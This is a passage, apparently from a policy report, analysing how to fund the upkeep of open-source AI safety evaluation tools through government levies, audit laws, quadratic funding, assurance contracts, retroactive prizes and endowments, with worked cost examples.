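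They would then compare, after the fall in valuations, tools funded by donors with large AI holdings and tools funded by donors with few. If the first group of donors cut their grants to tools by 40 per cent and the second by 15 per cent, the holdings would explain at most 25 percentage points of the larger cut. The comparison should count money paid rather than pledged, and continue for at least two years, since a grant awarded before the fall may keep a maintainer employed well into it. It should also count maintainers, because a smaller grant might pay for as many people if salaries had fallen, and record cuts to research at the same organisations, to show whether upkeep is cut first.

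Researchers could test separately for funders' influence, without waiting for a crash in AI company valuations. They could run the open tests paid for by Anthropic's shareholders and those paid for by other donors on the same models. If Claude did better against its rivals on the shareholders' tests, reviewers would have a reason to look at which behaviour the shareholders had left untested. The result would not prove bias, because the two groups may care about different behaviour.

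## Government money, mandatory audits and levies

A government can make people pay for safety tools, which neither a foundation nor a volunteer project can do. In the earlier example of ten organisations sharing the cost of three maintainers, any one organisation could gain by leaving the agreement, but a tax or a legal duty removes that choice.

Governments can also raise money from people who benefit from the tools without using them. In the same example, counting the public's benefit raised the best number of maintainers from three to seven, and taxpayers might pay for the additional four. Governments could instead charge AI developers, on the grounds that companies should pay to check the risks their own models create.

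Either method would still leave some free riding, because a government can tax only within its own borders. British taxpayers fund Inspect, for example, and researchers everywhere use it for free. A government can also misjudge how much to spend and which tools to fund.

### The argument for public AI

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that "if open source is to win, it must go public". Their argument is mainly about AI models. Older open-source software ran on ordinary computers, so most competent programmers could use it, change it and share the result. But somebody must supply the chips to run an open-weight model, and adapting it takes data, money and engineers. Tan and colleagues compare such models to a library whose free collection has grown so large that visitors must hire a private guide to find a book.

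They want governments to pay for running and adapting open models as well as training them. They think everyone should be able to build on the models, and that publicly accountable bodies, such as universities and national laboratories, should host them. They also want companies to commit to openness and safety, under legal pressure if necessary. One existing example is the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit that coordinates donated computing in several countries so that people can use public models for free.

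Tan and colleagues answer the objection that the market already provides cheap AI by arguing that companies can withdraw what they offer, as Alibaba did with the free version of its Qwen Code in April 2026. They reply to those who would rather regulate that rules can restrain companies but do little to guarantee that people have anything to use. They accept that public projects can be wasteful and that private interests may capture them, but point to successes such as GPS and the physics laboratory CERN. They ask governments to make better use of what they already spend on AI.

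Their own examples are mixed. The nonprofit LAION trained models on public supercomputers, and its audio model had 14 million downloads a month in January 2026, against 6 million for one of Meta's popular Llama models. But OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions with more than 10 million hours of processor time, has so far produced models that Tan and colleagues call "unremarkable" compared with the leading open ones. Earlier European projects divided the available computing among so many national efforts that none had enough for a frontier model.

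For safety tools, the argument is strongest where computing is the main cost, as it is for a hosted service. It is weaker for a library such as TransformerLens, which resembles the older kind of open source and needs a second maintainer more than it needs computing power. Tan and colleagues also suggest that a government that pays for a model could insist on access for auditors and keep old versions available. This would help nearly every tool, because outside researchers often can't confirm which version of a company's model they are testing, and better testing software can't fix that.

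### Institutes, grants and contracts

Britain funded Inspect by the most direct route. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it for its own testers, then released it for free. Nobody had to apply for a grant, and the people who wanted the features would also use them. But this support lasts only as long as the institute needs the tool. If the institute switched to a private framework, outside users would keep Inspect's code but could lose much of the staff time behind it. Government funding can also shrink while demand is growing, as it did when the institute gave Inspect Evals a smaller contract in autumn 2025.

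The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research, gave a grant to start the National Deep Inference Fabric. Tan and colleagues describe this service as closing an "activation gap" between having a model's files and being able to do research with them. For a doctoral student with an ordinary computer, the service may be more useful than another software library.

Research grants are normally for a fixed sum, but a hosted service costs more to run as it attracts users. Suppose a service has $1 million a year for computing and an average experiment costs $10. It can run 100,000 experiments, which gives 500 researchers 200 each. If the number of researchers rises to 2,000, each gets only 50, and the funder would have to increase the computing budget to $4 million a year to give each of them 200 again.

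The foundation's programme for open-source ecosystems comes closer to paying for upkeep. It helps teams build a lasting organisation around an existing open-source product. TransformerLens had many users but no such organisation when Meyer was asking donors for $5,000 a month. An organisation could have recruited a second maintainer and planned for Meyer's departure, but it would still have needed another source of income once the grant ended.

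Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, pays developers under contract to maintain and secure open-source components that much other software relies on, such as the data-transfer program curl. Maintainers with these contracts don't have to propose a research project to get paid.

Safety tools would probably do badly in a selection process that favours widely used software. About 500 public repositories relied on TransformerLens, whereas curl is part of a great many phones, cars and servers. A similar agency for safety tools would have to consider both how many people used a test and what could go wrong if it gave false results. The possible harm would be harder to measure than the number of users. Routine maintenance would also be awkward to put in a contract, because officials can check that a developer delivered a new feature but can't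 specify in advance what will break next year.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, combines public money with contributions from donors and companies, including $7.5 million from OpenAI. It pays for research on how to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers might use part of a grant to write software that other people find useful, but the fund exists to support research, so it is unlikely to pay someone a salary to fix bugs for those users. OpenAI's contribution alone would pay ten maintainers $150,000 a year each for five years.

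More research money could add to the maintenance problem, as the volunteers' new tests did at Inspect Evals. If 50 projects each published a tool that needed one day of work a month, maintaining them would take 600 days a year, or nearly three full-time jobs. The fund could reserve a small part of each grant for upkeep after the research ended. Five per cent of OpenAI's $7.5 million would be $375,000, enough to pay two and a half maintainers for a year.

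A researcher whose grant comes from a government-led fund with several contributors has less reason to worry about offending OpenAI than one who receives a gift from the company directly. The institute is in a more awkward position, because it tests AI companies' models while running a fund that those companies help pay for. OpenAI could decline to contribute again after an unfavourable test without giving a reason.

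### Audit duties as a source of demand

Lawmakers can also create demand for tools without spending public money. In July 2026, Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). From 2028, large AI developers must hire an independent auditor every year, a duty that California and New York do not impose (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The bill passed the state's Senate 52–5 and its House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

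The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result, according to the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must employ or hire people with technical expertise in model safety, and the developer must show them whatever they reasonably need to see.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate, which doesn't necessarily require testing a model. Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for hacking ability. A thorough auditor might rerun some of those tests in Inspect, while another might read the company's logs and interview its staff. The law may therefore add little demand for testing software, even though it creates a lot of work for auditors.

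The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer that fails to arrange an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $1 million every 11 minutes. Bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fines.

In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding". In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it said fulfilled its commitments under the accord, according to thezvi. Apollo will have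 six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

This work could help the shared tools, since Apollo and METR both use Inspect and may report or fix faults they find. Goodfire will use its own platform, so its contract creates demand for a private product. All four can do their jobs without contributing anything to free software.

Short deadlines make good maintenance more valuable but reduce what users contribute to it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to NPR, a standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. An evaluator with four days has too little time to spend two of them repairing a broken test, and she may have no time to send the project any repairs she does make.

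### Who pays the evaluators

More money is now reaching evaluators. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Vals AI, which builds benchmarks, announced a $40 million funding round the same month and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

None of this money has to reach the people who maintain shared software, because evaluators, like anyone else, can use the software for free. One per cent of METR's $71 million would employ three maintainers for about a year and a half. As a nonprofit, METR may be more willing than Vals AI to pay for a benefit that everyone shares.

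How evaluators should be funded is also disputed. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for the evaluators it has placed inside the company. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products, which NPR describes as a potential conflict of interest. Anthropic wrote on its blog that, in the long term, "funding should come from pooled or government sources", CNBC reports.

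METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But according to METR's description of its funding, it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Paying for Inspect's upkeep would not remove that dependence, because evaluators need access to models as well as testing software.

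Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license independent verification organisations that would check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". In July two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes such a scheme, and California has since enacted two related bills.

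Licensing would give a government a convenient way to collect money for tools. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten developers each pay $1 million a year for an audit. A 1 per cent surcharge would raise $100,000, which is less than one maintainer costs. A 5 per cent surcharge would raise $500,000, enough to pay for three. The government could also require licensed evaluators to publish any repairs they made to shared tools, which would cost them little.

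### A levy on developers

Nobody can stop a company from using Inspect, but a government can charge the company for something else it needs. Tan and colleagues mention the "light dues" that shipowners paid for lighthouses. A port can collect the dues when a ship docks, even though a lighthouse keeper cannot hide the light from ships that haven't paid.

Similarly, New York's RAISE Act bars a large developer from running a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the cost of administering the law, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law included this charge. The amended New York law takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls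 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois will also divide its administrative costs among large developers.

Both charges fall on AI developers, but they pay for regulators. New York may recover indirect as well as direct costs, so its office might be able to charge developers for a support contract on testing software it used. But the office will mostly review reports and disclosure statements, and may never need such software. A legislature that wanted to fund shared tools would do better to name them as a purpose of the levy.

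The levy's rate could be very low. The table shows what an illustrative levy of 0.01 per cent of revenue would raise from three companies. The figure for Anthropic uses its stated rate of revenue.

| Annual revenue | Levy | Maintainers at $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $50,000 | One for four months |
| $5 billion | $500,000 | 3 |
| $47 billion | $4.7 million | 31 |

Anthropic's share would be about ten times the $450,000 cost of three maintainers, and more than three-quarters of the $6 million roughly estimated earlier for 30 tools. The expense would be negligible for the company, so the serious objections to a levy are about who spends the money and whether the rate would stay so low.

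The $47 billion figure projects recent revenue over a whole year. Both state laws measure a company's size by its revenue in the previous calendar year, which is lower for a company that is growing quickly. A levy based on the previous year's revenue would therefore raise less at first. But it would be steadier than donations from shareholders, because a fall in Anthropic's share price doesn't reduce the revenue it has already earned.

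*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something close to a levy. Leading companies would put 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay outside assessors, so that no company paid its own. To illustrate the risk of companies paying their own assessors, the paper cites Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there.

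Koivula and Tlaie's plan depends on companies agreeing to join, so the largest could save $50 million a year by staying out. They are encouraged by the German inspection bodies known as TÜV, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. But a developer whose model helps a criminal may leave most of the damage to other people, so it has less reason to join voluntarily than a brewer who could lose his own brewery to a faulty boiler. A law could make the contributions compulsory and let the fund support tools as well as assessors. One per cent of the largest contribution, or $500,000 a year, would pay for three maintainers of such tools.

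A levy might crowd out some existing support, because a company that funds a tool for goodwill could decide it had now paid its share. But NVIDIA would still have commercial reasons to maintain garak.

### Budgets, politics and suppliers

A tool can lose public funding for reasons unrelated to its quality. The Trump administration reorganised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that industry sources told The New York Times the centre had been "sidelined". The centre had used a test from Inspect Evals. If it had also been the project's main funder, a change of government could have left the maintainers without work.

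Politicians also influence which tests get attention. Hatheway notes that the centre largely focuses on national security. An agency with that focus would have more reason to pay for hacking tests than to maintain a test of whether chatbots flatter their users.

State levies face a more direct threat. According to Government Technology, the Trump administration opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and a presidential order puts federal broadband money at risk for states that do not comply with its limits. If Congress or the courts overrode New York's law, its charge on developers would presumably end. A federal law would be safer from that kind of challenge. U.S. Senators Young and Cantwell have introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to establish standards and evaluation tools for AI. If it passed, Congress would still have to fund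 maintenance each year.

Procurement rules create another problem. A government usually has to show that it is buying a defined service at a fair price, and a firm that has never worked on the tool may win the contract. Someone maintaining a library for $5,000 a month may not even have time for the paperwork. A nonprofit could bid on behalf of several tools and employ their existing maintainers. Tan and colleagues' point about making better use of current spending also applies here. An agency that already buys tests from contractors could require them to contribute their fixes to the shared project.

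Public spending can also enrich the companies that a government is trying to restrain. Hatheway reports that private owners control nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a public service will often have to rent computers from them or buy chips from their suppliers. Tan and colleagues add that Meta and other companies would benefit if taxpayers made open models cheaper to run, because products built on those models would become more valuable. Lee and colleagues recommend public funding for the software that runs models, which could also help a chip maker if the code worked best on its hardware.

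Taxpayers who paid to maintain Inspect or Petri would be subsidising AI companies that use the tools for free. A levy would recover some of that subsidy, but the companies would probably want a say in which tools received the money. Under New York's law, the regulator sets each company's share and spends what it collects on its own work. A similar arrangement for tools could keep the companies out of funding decisions if the regulator had staff who understood the software.

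## Pooled voluntary funding: matching, conditional pledges, retroactive prizes and endowments

Economists and programmers have designed ways to fund public goods without a levy, leaving people free to refuse. In the example of ten equal organisations, three maintainers cost $450,000 a year, or $45,000 per organisation, and each organisation gains about $83,000. A voluntary scheme has to make free riding less attractive or find someone willing to pay for benefits that go to others.

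### Quadratic funding

A sponsor who wants to support useful software often doesn't know which software people find useful. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed letting small donors steer the sponsor's money. Under their rule, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

One gift of $10,000 yields $10,000, because the square cancels the square root. A hundred gifts of $100 also total $10,000, but their square roots, 10 each, add up to 1,000, and squaring that gives the project $1,000,000. The sponsor pays the other $990,000, if the matching pool has that much.

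The rule matches gifts more generously when there are more donors because free riding gets worse as a group grows. A tool's only user gets the whole benefit of every dollar she gives, so she needs no subsidy. One of ten equal users gets a tenth of the benefit and gives too little unless each of his dollars brings in nine more, which is exactly what the formula adds when ten gifts are equal. In the example, each organisation would give $4,500, and the formula would turn the total of $45,000 into the $450,000 needed for three maintainers. Buterin and his co-authors prove that, in general, if donors are selfish and the pool is unlimited, giving settles at the level that satisfies Samuelson's condition.

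But the sponsor has paid $405,000 of the $450,000, and Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that gifts will cover only a small part of the cost of a widely used good. A sponsor who already knew that the tool had ten equal users could offer a fixed nine-to-one match and get the same three maintainers. Quadratic funding is therefore mostly a way for a sponsor to learn what people value.

Donors usually offer much less. In 2025 a large AI safety funder began pledging to match outside gifts at rates such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars for each dollar given, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). With a one-to-one match, none of the ten organisations would give anything, because the first dollar would be worth only 80 cents to the giver. With a three-to-one match, they would stop giving once 0.6 of a maintainer was funded. Real donors are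 less selfish than this, so such pledges may still attract gifts.

Because no sponsor has an unlimited pool, Buterin and colleagues suggest paying a fraction α of the quadratic amount plus a fraction 1 − α of the sum of the gifts. If α were one half, the ten organisations would end up with 1.2 maintainers, and the sponsor's bill would fall from $405,000 to $147,000. If α were one tenth, the organisations would give nothing, because ten users are too few for such a weak match to persuade any of them to contribute.

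Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that has made grants to open-source projects since 2019, handles the limit differently. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) explains that each round has a fixed pool, usually of $50,000 to $200,000. Gitcoin calculates what the formula would pay each project and scales all the payments down to fit, so one project's success reduces what the others get. Suppose an interpretability library raises $10,000 from 100 donors giving $100 each, and a general coding tool raises the same amount from 1,000 donors giving $10 each. The library would receive about $9,000 of a $100,000 pool, and the coding tool about $91,000. Most rounds limit the share that any one project can take, which would narrow this gap.

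If donors are selfish, that split is defensible, because a good with 1,000 users suffers more from free riding than one with 100. But people also give to projects they have heard of or whose developers they know. Miller and his co-authors interviewed eight volunteer organisers, six of whom said that the original formula favoured the most popular projects, and one reported hearing it called a "popularity contest". Their paper also proves that the formula overfunds a good when donors care about one another's benefit. Buterin and colleagues had noticed this conflict, since they wanted to support communities but their formula works only if members of a community don't act together. Many interpretability researchers know each other, so a round for their tools would have this problem from the start.

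### Fake donors and real rounds

Dishonest donors are a bigger threat. Suppose α is one tenth and a fraudster poses as 20 people who each give $100 to her own project. She pays $2,000, and the quadratic part of the formula alone returns $4,000. Buterin and colleagues conclude that quadratic funding "simply cannot get off the ground" without reliable identity checks.

They expect openly organised cartels to be less stable. If 100 people each put in $1,000 and share the proceeds, each makes a profit of $9,000. A member who secretly keeps her $1,000 but still takes her share makes $801 more, so every member is tempted to cheat. A project can avoid this problem by rewarding its donors directly. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants*, an account by people who ran such rounds, reports that projects did better when they promised their donors free cryptocurrency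 tokens.

Gitcoin now uses a variant of quadratic funding that gives a smaller match when a project's donors resemble one another. Miller and colleagues, who designed the variant, report that Gitcoin has used it in 89 per cent of rounds since its introduction. Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) shows that a project with fewer donors can receive a much larger match. One project raised $250 from 79 people and got a match of $356, while another raised $80 from 41 people and got $5,298. Gitcoin's staff told applicants that the variant favours projects whose donors come from several communities and also give to other projects. This may well catch fraud, but it could also penalise an honest interpretability library whose donors are all interpretability researchers. Gitcoin also removed two projects from that round for offering donors something in return.

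The sums are small compared with a maintainer's salary. In those spring 2025 rounds, 9,991 donors gave $95,278 to 235 projects, and sponsors added $600,000. The most successful developer tools each received a $20,000 match, which would pay a maintainer on $150,000 a year for about seven weeks. Cervone's *A longitudinal assessment of Gitcoin Grants impact on open source developer activity* reports that each matching dollar attracted 75 cents in gifts over an earlier four-year period. In spring 2025, it attracted 16 cents. The comparison is rough because the rounds differ in scope, but sponsors clearly provided most of the money in spring 2025.

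The three spring rounds covered developer tools, applications and infrastructure, largely for blockchains, and none was for AI safety. A round for safety tools would be harder to manipulate, because an organiser could restrict it to known research groups, companies and institutes, and inventing 20 of those is much harder than creating 20 online wallets. It would still need a sponsor for most of the cost.

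### Pledges that pay if the drive fails

Crowdfunding sites often use an assurance contract, under which donors pay only if the total reaches a target. This protects a donor from wasting money on a project that never happens, but it gives her no reason to contribute if others will reach the target without her.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a modification called the dominant assurance contract. If the drive fails, the organiser returns the pledges and also pays a bonus to everyone who pledged. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) shows that pledging can then be a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever other people do.

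Suppose an organiser asks each of the ten organisations to pledge $45,000 towards funding three maintainers. She will go ahead only if all ten agree. If fewer do, she will pay $5,000 to each organisation that pledged. The table shows one organisation's gain in thousands of dollars. The lower rows are for a version that needs only nine pledges, of $50,000 each.

| Pledges required | What the other nine do | Gain from pledging | Gain from refusing |
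|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | All nine pledge | 38 | 0 |
| All ten | At least one refuses | 5 | 0 |
| Nine | All nine pledge | 33 | 83 |
| Nine | Exactly eight pledge | 33 | 0 |
| Nine | Fewer than eight pledge | 5 | 0 |

When all ten must sign, each organisation does better by pledging, whatever it expects the others to do. If it expects them all to sign, it pledges to get the maintainers, and if it expects a refusal, it pledges to collect the $5,000 bonus. Without the bonus, an organisation that expected a refusal would gain nothing by pledging and might not reply. If everyone reasons like this, the drive succeeds and the organiser never pays a bonus, though she needs $45,000 in reserve to pay the other nine if one organisation refuses.

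If nine of the ten pledges are enough, an organisation that expects the other nine to sign does better by refusing. Tabarrok finds that the tool can still get funded, with nine organisations paying and one riding free. But each of the ten would prefer to be the free rider, and the contract doesn't specify which one will be. Requiring all ten pledges solves that problem, but then the drive fails if even one organisation, such as a university department, can't get a signature in time.

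The rule also depends on the organisations believing that a failed drive means no maintainers. If one refused, the other nine would have good reason to try again without it, which in the earlier calculation left the outsider $77,000 better off. An organisation that expected this second drive would compare $77,000 with $38,000 and refuse to join the first. Buterin and colleagues make a related objection that Tabarrok's result depends on the good being worthless below a sharp threshold. This may be roughly true of a bridge, but two maintainers are still much better than none.

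Tabarrok's simplest case also assumes that the organiser knows what the tool is worth to everyone. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how much she could raise without knowing this. Suppose each user's benefit could be anything from nothing to $1,000 and only the user knows the figure. The organiser does best by requiring about half the users to sign. With 100 users, whose benefits total about $50,000, she can expect to make about $2,000 before paying for the work. With 10,000 users and $5 million of benefit, she can expect about $20,000.

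The amount grows with the square root of the number of users, because a user who isn't mainly after the bonus will sign only if her signature might decide the outcome. The chance of that is about 8 per cent among 100 users and 4 per cent among 400. Tabarrok's own paper has the profit growing in proportion to the number of users, which the post treats as a mathematical error. If the post is right, these contracts are much better suited to ten institutes that know each other's needs than to the owners of the 500 repositories that rely on TransformerLens.

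Experiments provide some support for the basic idea. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok cites a laboratory test by Cason and Zubrickas in which refund bonuses increased the provision of public goods. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) took assurance contracts from the laboratory to a pilot field experiment on paying farmers to manage land in ways that benefit the environment. Neither test involved anything like a software library that needs continued funding.

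A hosted service is easier to fund through conditional pledges than open-source code is. Tabarrok shows that if the organiser can exclude non-payers, pledging is the best choice however many pledges she requires. The operator of a shared computing service could offer a year's access only to groups that pledged, but nobody can restrict access to code under the MIT licence in this way.

### Paying for tools that have proved useful

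Retroactive funding pays for work after it has proved useful, because it is easier to see that researchers rely on a library than to predict that they will. This suits maintenance in one respect, since nobody has to specify next year's repairs in a contract. But the maintainer needs an income while she does the work, and she may never win a prize.

An investor can take over that risk by buying an impact certificate, which entitles its holder to some or all of any later prize. Suppose a year of work on a tool costs $150,000, the prize comes two years later, and half of such tools win one. An investor who wants 10 per cent a year needs $181,500 back on average, so the prize must be $363,000. Investors fund two tools, for $300,000 in total, for each one that wins. The funder pays about a fifth more than if she had given both teams grants, but she doesn't have to choose which teams to fund in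 advance. If only one in three of her own grants would have produced a useful tool, each success would have cost her $450,000, and the prize would be cheaper.

This works only if investors trust the funder to pay, and small trials have so far given them little reason to. In 2023 Manifund tried certificates on forecasting projects, with $20,000 to $40,000 for prizes and investment. The market worked, but its organisers thought the projects were probably weaker than those from an ordinary grant round. When they offered certificates for entries to a $225,000 essay contest on AI, only five essays were signed up.

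Somebody also has to measure usefulness. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, lets chosen voters decide which projects deserve a retroactive reward. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines several voting rules, including a quadratic one that adds up the square roots of the votes each person gives a project. Optimism's voters can't split their votes among many accounts, but they can still trade favours. Suppose two voters have 100 votes each and support different projects. If each backs only her own favourite, each project scores 10. If each gives 50 votes to both projects, each project scores 2 × √50, or about 14, a gain of 41 per cent. Ten voters who each split their votes equally among their ten favourite projects would more than triple each project's score.

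Automatic measures are no safer. The tea project set out to reward open-source packages with tokens based on measurements of the packages, and people responded by flooding a public index with fake packages. Retroactive funders of safety tools would have fewer candidates and could read the code, but they would face the harder task of counting faults that didn't happen. A maintainer's best work may be preventing a fault that would have given a government institute wrong scores.

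A prize can also encourage recklessness, because the funder rewards good outcomes but can't fine anyone for bad ones. Suppose a new hacking test has an even chance of doing $1 million of good or of giving criminals methods that do $2 million of harm. On average, society would lose $500,000, but an investor who might win a prize for the good outcome and pays nothing for the bad one would still back it. A funder could announce in advance that it won't reward any project that takes such a gamble, even if it turns out well.

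### Endowments

An endowment invests its donations and spends only a small share each year, so it can in principle support a tool indefinitely. If it spends 4 per cent a year, it needs $11.25 million to pay three maintainers a total of $450,000 a year. Free riding is no longer a problem once the fund exists, because the tool needs no further donations, but donors must first provide the full $11.25 million.

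The Open Source Endowment, which the investor Konstantin Vinogradov launched publicly in February 2026, aims to support open-source software in general. By April it held about $750,000 from nearly 110 donors, according to Root.cz's *Open Source Endowment chce financovat open source z výnosů trvalého fondu* (2026). It plans to spend 5 per cent a year, or about $37,000, which would pay one maintainer for three months. At launch it intended to make grants of about $5,000, according to OpenNET's *Учреждён фонд Open Source Endowment, формирующий целевой капитал для финансирования открытого ПО*. It could make about seven grants of that size a year.

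The endowment's selection rules are more promising than its size. It considers both a project's value, measured by downloads and dependent packages, and the risk to its upkeep, such as having very few maintainers or no other funding. It excludes projects funded by companies or venture capital, so garak and Promptfoo would be ineligible. TransformerLens would score highly for risk, but the endowment, like Germany's agency, might find that too little other software depends on it to justify a grant.

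An endowment's income can also fall behind salaries. The fund hopes to earn 7 to 8 per cent and spend 5, which leaves 2 to 3 per cent for growth. If maintainers' pay rises by 6 per cent a year, the endowment will pay for fewer of them every year.

The larger objection to endowments is that most of the money goes unspent. The Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) describes a philanthropic programme that will give $10.1 million over two years to 18 projects that make software for the life sciences. That is about $280,000 per project per year, nearly enough for two maintainers. An endowment of the same size that spent 5 per cent a year would give each project about $28,000 a year. Getting ten times as much now would greatly help a project with one overworked maintainer, although the grants end after two years and the endowment would keep paying.

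For AI safety tools, the case for spending sooner is probably stronger. An evaluation framework may be obsolete in ten years, and many donors to the field expect the most important period to come before then. A donor could pay three maintainers for ten years with $4.5 million, even if investment returns only kept pace with salaries. The $11.25 million endowment costs two and a half times as much, and the extra money would fund maintenance after those ten years, when the tool may have no users. An endowment for safety tools in general, which could move its grants from old tools to new ones, would be easier to justify than one for Inspect.

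### Dues and company pledges

Regular users could also form a consortium and pay annual dues. In the version of the example where one large institute gains five times as much from the tool as each of nine smaller organisations, this would leave everyone better off than if the institute paid alone. When the institute pays alone for one maintainer, it comes out $58,000 ahead and each smaller organisation gains $42,000. If they all shared the cost of 4.6 maintainers in proportion to their benefit, the institute would pay $246,000 and come out $270,000 ahead, and each smaller organisation would pay $49,000 and come out $54,000 ahead.

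A small member would still do better by leaving. The other nine would then want 4.2 maintainers, and the one that left would gain $99,000 without paying. To keep that member, the consortium would have to offer it a members-only benefit worth about $45,000 a year, more than nine-tenths of the member's dues. Faster answers to bug reports might be worth that to a company testing a model days before release, but a university group could probably wait. The consortium could charge small research groups little or nothing and collect most of its income from a few organisations with urgent deadlines.

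Members could also receive a seat on the committee that sets priorities. If votes were proportional to dues, AI companies could outvote everyone else on which tests to repair first. Giving each member one vote would prevent that but make large dues less attractive.

AI companies and governments already pool money for research. The Alignment Project now has £27 million, according to UK AISI, and chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in its first round. Both the Alignment Project and the companies' AI Safety Fund have the staff and procedures to collect and distribute contributions, so adding a maintenance budget would be easier than starting a new consortium.

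A company can also promise a fixed sum for each developer it employs. Chad Whitacre, who is now on the Open Source Endowment's board, founded the Open Source Pledge to encourage companies to pay maintainers. A fixed rate makes it easy to see who has paid. If the rate were $2,000 a year per developer, a company with 1,000 developers would give $2 million a year, enough for 13 maintainers, and a small testing firm with 20 developers could join for $40,000.

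Such a promise relies on reputation, because a company that ignores it loses some goodwill. That loss matters more to a business that recruits programmers than to a government institute. If the company chooses the recipients, it will probably favour software its own developers use every day. That could help Inspect, but an AI company's developers use hundreds of other packages, and most of the money would go to those. A pledge specifically for safety tools would direct more money to them, but fewer companies would have a reason to sign.

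### Matching money to the three bills

The schemes differ in when the money arrives, how long it lasts and whether an organiser can withhold anything from people who don't pay. A scheme that suits a new tool may therefore be a poor way to pay for its maintenance or computing.

| Mechanism | Writing a tool | Maintaining it | Running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic funding | Good for learning which small projects users want | Weak, because income changes with every round | Can buy a fixed amount of computing |
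| Dominant assurance contract | Good for a defined tool with a few known users | Needs a new drive each year and a believable threat to stop | Good for hosted services that can exclude non-payers |
| Retroactive funding | Good if an investor pays the early costs | Rewards years of upkeep, but pays late | Poor, because computing bills arrive monthly |
| Endowment | Poor, because the yearly income is small | Good once the fund is large | Steady, but does not grow with use |
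| Membership consortium | Can commission features that members want | Good if a few members need fast support | Good, because dues can rise with use |
| Company pledge per developer | Possible, if companies choose new projects | Good for tools that their own developers use | Possible, especially through computing credits |
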